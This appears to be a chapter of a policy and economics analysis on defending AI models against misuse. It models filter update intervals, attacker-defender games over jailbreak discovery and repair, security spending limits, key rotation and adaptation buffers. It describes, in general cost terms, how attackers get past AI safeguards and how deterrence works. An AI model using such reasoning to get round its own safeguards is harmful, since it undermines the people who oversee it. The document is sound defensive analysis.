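The assumption of steady growth is more of a problem. Piet and colleagues' data can't show whether their detector's miss rate rose steadily. Losses can also jump when someone publishes a working jailbreak. Suppose a published jailbreak adds $300,000 a month to the losses of a developer that updates every two months. On average the next update is a month away, so waiting for it costs $300,000, whereas a repair within two days would limit the loss to about $20,000. Developers therefore need a fast process for emergency repairs as well as a schedule for regular updates.

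An update may also fail to bring losses back to zero. If every update leaves the same remaining loss, the best interval doesn't change, because that loss is the same whichever interval the developer chooses. But if each update leaves more than the last, losses will keep rising however often the developer updates, and the developer will need a different kind of defence.

An update can add false positives, as Fable 5's new classifier did, so *K* should include them as well as staff time and computing. They continue every month until someone improves the filter, and a developer that ignores them will update too hastily.

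The formula works best for frequent, moderate losses, such as those from fraud. A biology filter might prevent nothing for ten years and then prevent a catastrophe, and nobody can estimate a monthly growth rate from such a record. The formula also doesn't apply to released weights.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

The update formula assumes that attacks build up at the same rate whatever the developer does, but real attackers may give up if the work is no longer worthwhile. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before choosing. The developer first decides how much to spend on defence, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw.

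The developer can spend money on automated testing and human red-teaming, which help it find flaws before an attacker uses them. It can also spend on incident response, which ends a break-in sooner. Let *m* be the rate at which the developer finds flaws, *μ* the rate at which it repairs them after a break-in, and *a* the attacker's search effort, scaled to equal the rate at which the attacker finds flaws. The attacker finds a flaw first with probability *a*/(*a* + *m*), and can then use it for an average of 1/*μ*.

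If the flaw is worth *v* per unit of time and each unit of effort costs *w*, the attacker's expected profit is

(*v*/*μ*) × *a*/(*a* + *m*) − *wa*.

At *a* = 0, an extra unit of effort changes the profit by *v*/(*mμ*) − *w*. Searching is therefore not worth starting if

*mμ* ≥ *v*/*w*.

Because the condition depends on the product of *m* and *μ*, fast repair can make up for slow discovery. Suppose *v* = 4, *w* = 1, and both *m* and *μ* are 1. The attacker's optimal effort is 1, and the attacker wins the race half the time. If the developer doubles both rates, their product reaches 4 and the attacker makes no effort.

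Whether the developer should aim for full deterrence depends on the price. In the main numerical example, a break-in costs the developer 8 per unit of time. Full deterrence is worthwhile if an extra unit of discovery costs at most 1, or if an extra unit of repair costs at most 0.25. If discovery costs 2 or more and repair costs 6 or more, the developer should buy nothing extra and accept the 50% chance of a break-in. If discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, it should buy a little of both, which cuts the chance to a third. Making attacks unaffordable, which is Vassilev's goal, can therefore cost the developer more than it saves.

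The best amount of discovery can rise and then fall as attacks become more expensive. The table uses prices of 0.6 for discovery and 1.2 for repair. The first two rows come from the paper, and the others follow from its formulas.

| Attacker's cost per unit of effort | Best discovery rate | Best repair rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 1.00 | 2.40 | Attacks continue |
| 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.30 | Attacks continue |
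| 0.6 | 3.65 | 1.83 | Attacker deterred |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | Attacker deterred |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Attacker deterred at no extra cost |

When attacks are very cheap, deterrence would cost far too much, so the developer spends its money on ending break-ins quickly. As attacks become more expensive, extra spending on discovery has more effect, so the developer spends more on it. Once the developer can afford full deterrence, it can cut back whenever the attacker's costs rise further.

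In the third row, the discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate has to reach 4/0.6, or 6.67. A developer that can't speed up repair has to raise discovery from 1 to 6.67, which costs 3.40. If it can improve both, it needs only 3.65 for discovery and 1.83 for repair, which costs 2.58, about a quarter less. Majumdar and Chavan call their parameters "illustrative rather than calibrated", so although the example supports paying attention to repair, a real company can't use it to decide how to divide its budget.

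An improved defence can also make attackers try harder for a while. If *v*/*w* is 16 and the repair rate is 1, raising the discovery rate from 1 to 4 raises the attacker's optimal effort from 3 to 4, because the attacker has to work harder to win the race. The chance of a break-in still falls from 75% to 50%. If a developer sees more attempts after an upgrade, that doesn't necessarily mean the upgrade failed.

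The model has two limits. It measures harm by how long a flaw stays usable, so in the model a repair ends the harm. That may be roughly true of a jailbreak used to run a stream of scams, but instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after the developer blocks the jailbreak that produced them. The attacker in the model also compares costs with gains and knows how strong the defence is. In practice, a state with a huge budget or a hobbyist who enjoys the challenge may continue long after a criminal would have stopped.

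### Two older models of security spending

Majumdar and Chavan summarise Gordon and Loeb's 2002 model as a trade-off between security spending and the expected loss from a breach. Its best-known result is that, under certain conditions, an organisation should spend at most 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without protection. The model doesn't include an attacker who responds to the defences.

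A simple case shows where that number comes from. Let *E* be the expected loss without protection, and suppose that spending *z* reduces it to *Ee*^(−*bz*), where *b* measures how effective the spending is. The total cost, *z* + *Ee*^(−*bz*), is lowest when *z* = ln(*bE*)/*b*. As a share of the original loss, this is

*z*/*E* = ln(*bE*)/(*bE*),

which is never more than 1/*e*. With an expected loss of $1 million, the organisation should spend at most $368,000. If protection is more effective, so that *bE* = 10, it should spend only $230,000, which reduces the loss to $100,000. If *bE* is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than a dollar, and the organisation should spend nothing.

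The limit depends on each extra dollar buying less protection than the one before. Suppose a company could prevent the whole $1 million loss by isolating its network for $600,000, and anything cheaper would prevent none of it. The company should spend the $600,000, even though that is well above the limit. Protecting model weights against leading states may be like this, because one unguarded route can make the rest of the spending useless. The expected loss also has to include harm to other people, or an AI developer will spend too little.

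*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) presents a game about timing, motivated by attackers who secretly steal things like cryptographic keys. Two players compete for a resource. Either can take control at any time by paying for a move, but neither can see who has control until someone moves. A developer might therefore replace a secret key without knowing whether anyone has stolen it.

Van Dijk and colleagues consider takeovers that are complete, and *BG-FlipIn* (2025) likewise assumes that nobody can control part of the resource. It uses a version in which both players move at regular intervals from a random starting time. Suppose the attacker steals a key every *A* months and the defender replaces it every *T* months, with *T* no longer than *A*. The attacker moves during a fraction *T*/*A* of the defender's intervals and then keeps control for half an interval on average, so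 the attacker has control for

*T*/(2*A*)

of the time. If thefts happen every four months and the defender replaces the key every two, the attacker has a working key a quarter of the time.

If the attacker's control in FlipIt costs the defender *B* a month, the average cost is *K*/*T* + *BT*/(2*A*), which is the earlier update formula with *λ* = *B*/*A*. With *B* = $400,000, *A* = 4 months and *K* = $200,000, the best interval is again two months. One reason losses might grow steadily, then, is that the chance of an unnoticed theft rises with every day since the last change.

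It also gives a point at which to stop. Replacing the key is worthwhile only if the lowest possible cost, √(2*KB*/*A*), is less than *B*, which means that

*K* < *AB*/2.

If the attacker steals the key every month instead of every four months, *AB*/2 falls to $200,000, which is the cost of replacing the key. If thefts become any more frequent, the defender loses money by replacing the key and should look for another way to protect whatever it opens.

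| Model | Where it applies | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Update formula | Losses build up steadily, and an update removes them | A published attack makes losses jump |
| Majumdar and Chavan | Attackers weigh costs against gains, and repair ends the harm | Attackers ignore costs, or the harm outlasts the repair |
| Gordon and Loeb | Each extra dollar buys less protection, and attackers don't adapt | Protection works only above a minimum level of spending |
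| FlipIt | Takeovers are complete and hidden, and a move reverses them | The attacker keeps a copy, as with stolen weights |

FlipIt fits API keys and staff passwords, which a company can cancel. It fits watermark keys less well, because text forged with an old key may stay in circulation. It doesn't describe a jailbreak that works on only some requests, because that gives the attacker partial control.

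### When to relax a control

A developer has good reason to relax a control when the marginal harm of what it blocks has fallen. The earlier section on loosening filters uses a blocking threshold to show how this affects individual requests. The fall in marginal harm also affects how often the developer should update the filter and whether to keep it at all.

Suppose attacks would cost $400,000 a month without a filter, and the update figures stay the same as before. As part of the harm shifts to other tools, this loss and its growth after each update shrink in proportion.

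| Share of the original marginal harm | Loss without the filter, per month | Best update interval | Cost with the filter, per month | Saving, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $400,000 | 2 months | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 50% | $200,000 | 2.8 months | $141,000 | $59,000 |
| 25% | $100,000 | 4 months | $100,000 | None |

When the harm falls to half its original level, the developer should keep the filter but update it less often. At a quarter, the filter no longer saves anything. This comparison leaves out false positives. If blocking harmless requests costs customers $80,000 a month, the developer should loosen or remove the filter once the harm falls to half. The costs of past updates shouldn't affect the decision, because removing the filter won't recover them.

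A developer can also relax an old control when a better one replaces it, but a lower miss rate alone doesn't justify this. Suppose the old filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the new one misses 5%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 0.5%, so switching off the old filter lets through ten times as many harmful requests. If the new filter catches everything the old one does, switching off the old one lets through no more. The developer should therefore run both for a while and check what only the old one catches.

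Some replacements also need less upkeep. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee describe detection as a "depreciating flow", which defenders have to renew as attackers improve. Permanently removing a dangerous ability works against future attackers too. For example, instead of monitoring an AI agent's payments for signs of fraud, a bank could give the agent no way to make payments.

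Nagaraj and Lee also claim that detection can't substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. This claim depends on their assumption that human review can't stop an irreversible action. The assumption fits a system that acts in milliseconds, but not one that holds a large payment until a person approves it.

A lack of recent attacks isn't a good reason to relax a control. In the Stackelberg game, a developer that has fully deterred the attacker sees no attacks, but the attacks resume if the developer cuts its defences. To check whether a filter is still needed, the developer can test what freely available models can do, then loosen the filter for a small share of users while keeping the old version ready to restore.

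### Using the time that protection buys

Relaxing a filter because other models have caught up adds little harm, but by then the danger it guarded against is more widespread than ever. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that society should prepare for this point while the protection still works. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first model with a dangerous ability appearing and that ability becoming widely available.

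Toner was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, locking down weights and adding safeguards. The best models keep getting more expensive to train, but matching any fixed level of ability quickly becomes cheaper. A government that wants to stop people from reaching that level therefore has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough and every landowner is a suspect.

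She still favours keeping new abilities private for months or years, because defenders could use the time to train the staff of power and water companies, build new security tools into common software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpile protective equipment. Better forecasts of dangerous abilities would let this work start sooner.

The benefit of a delay depends on its length and on how fast defenders work. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have vulnerable systems and defenders can secure 50 a month. A four-month delay leaves 800 exposed when the ability spreads. Doubling either the delay or the pace of work reduces that to 600. If defenders do nothing, all 1,000 are exposed, however long the delay.

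Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, worry that the time gained from buffers will be wasted. They draw a comparison with China, which kept Covid-19 out for about two years. Its vaccines were less effective than Western ones and too few elderly people took them, so many people died when the restrictions ended. They argue that giving defenders a powerful model isn't enough. Hospitals and port authorities also need tools designed for their systems and engineers to install them, and governments will have to pay for much of this. Buffers also have drawbacks, since they delay useful products, make developers' claims harder to check, and divide organisations into those with access and those without.

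By one estimate, open-weight models trail the leading ones by about eight months, somewhat longer than the AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks. Even eight months would be a short time to replace a hospital's computer systems.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they write that restrictions gain at most a few months, and that governments trying to extend that time would have to control open-weight models and eventually research. They would rather put the effort into resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. For years, freely available tools have found software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have adopted them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes of this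 kind were painful, and that governments have done too little to prepare for this one.

They disagree with Toner less than this suggests. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and she opposes indefinite restrictions. They differ mainly on how much a few extra months are worth, which depends on whether defenders use them. Defenders seem to be struggling to keep up. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes repairs as lagging behind AI's discovery of new flaws. It also reports that in June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, from five English-speaking allies, urged company boards to act within months rather than years.

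A more pessimistic objection is that adaptation may be impossible. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that attackers and defenders stay in balance only if the advantage shifts slowly compared with how fast they adapt. If AI suddenly allowed a small group to make a potent biological weapon, humanity might have no chance to respond. Toner concedes that her strategy could fail if AI advances very fast, or if someone finds a way to make models that are already public much better at hacking. She still thinks the time is better used to prepare than to try to restrict access forever.

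The objection is strongest for biology, where one successful attack could be catastrophic and new vaccines take time to develop and distribute. This supports longer protection in biology, provided that defenders use the extra time. In cybersecurity, companies can fix many flaws within weeks, so even a buffer of a few months can prevent much harm.
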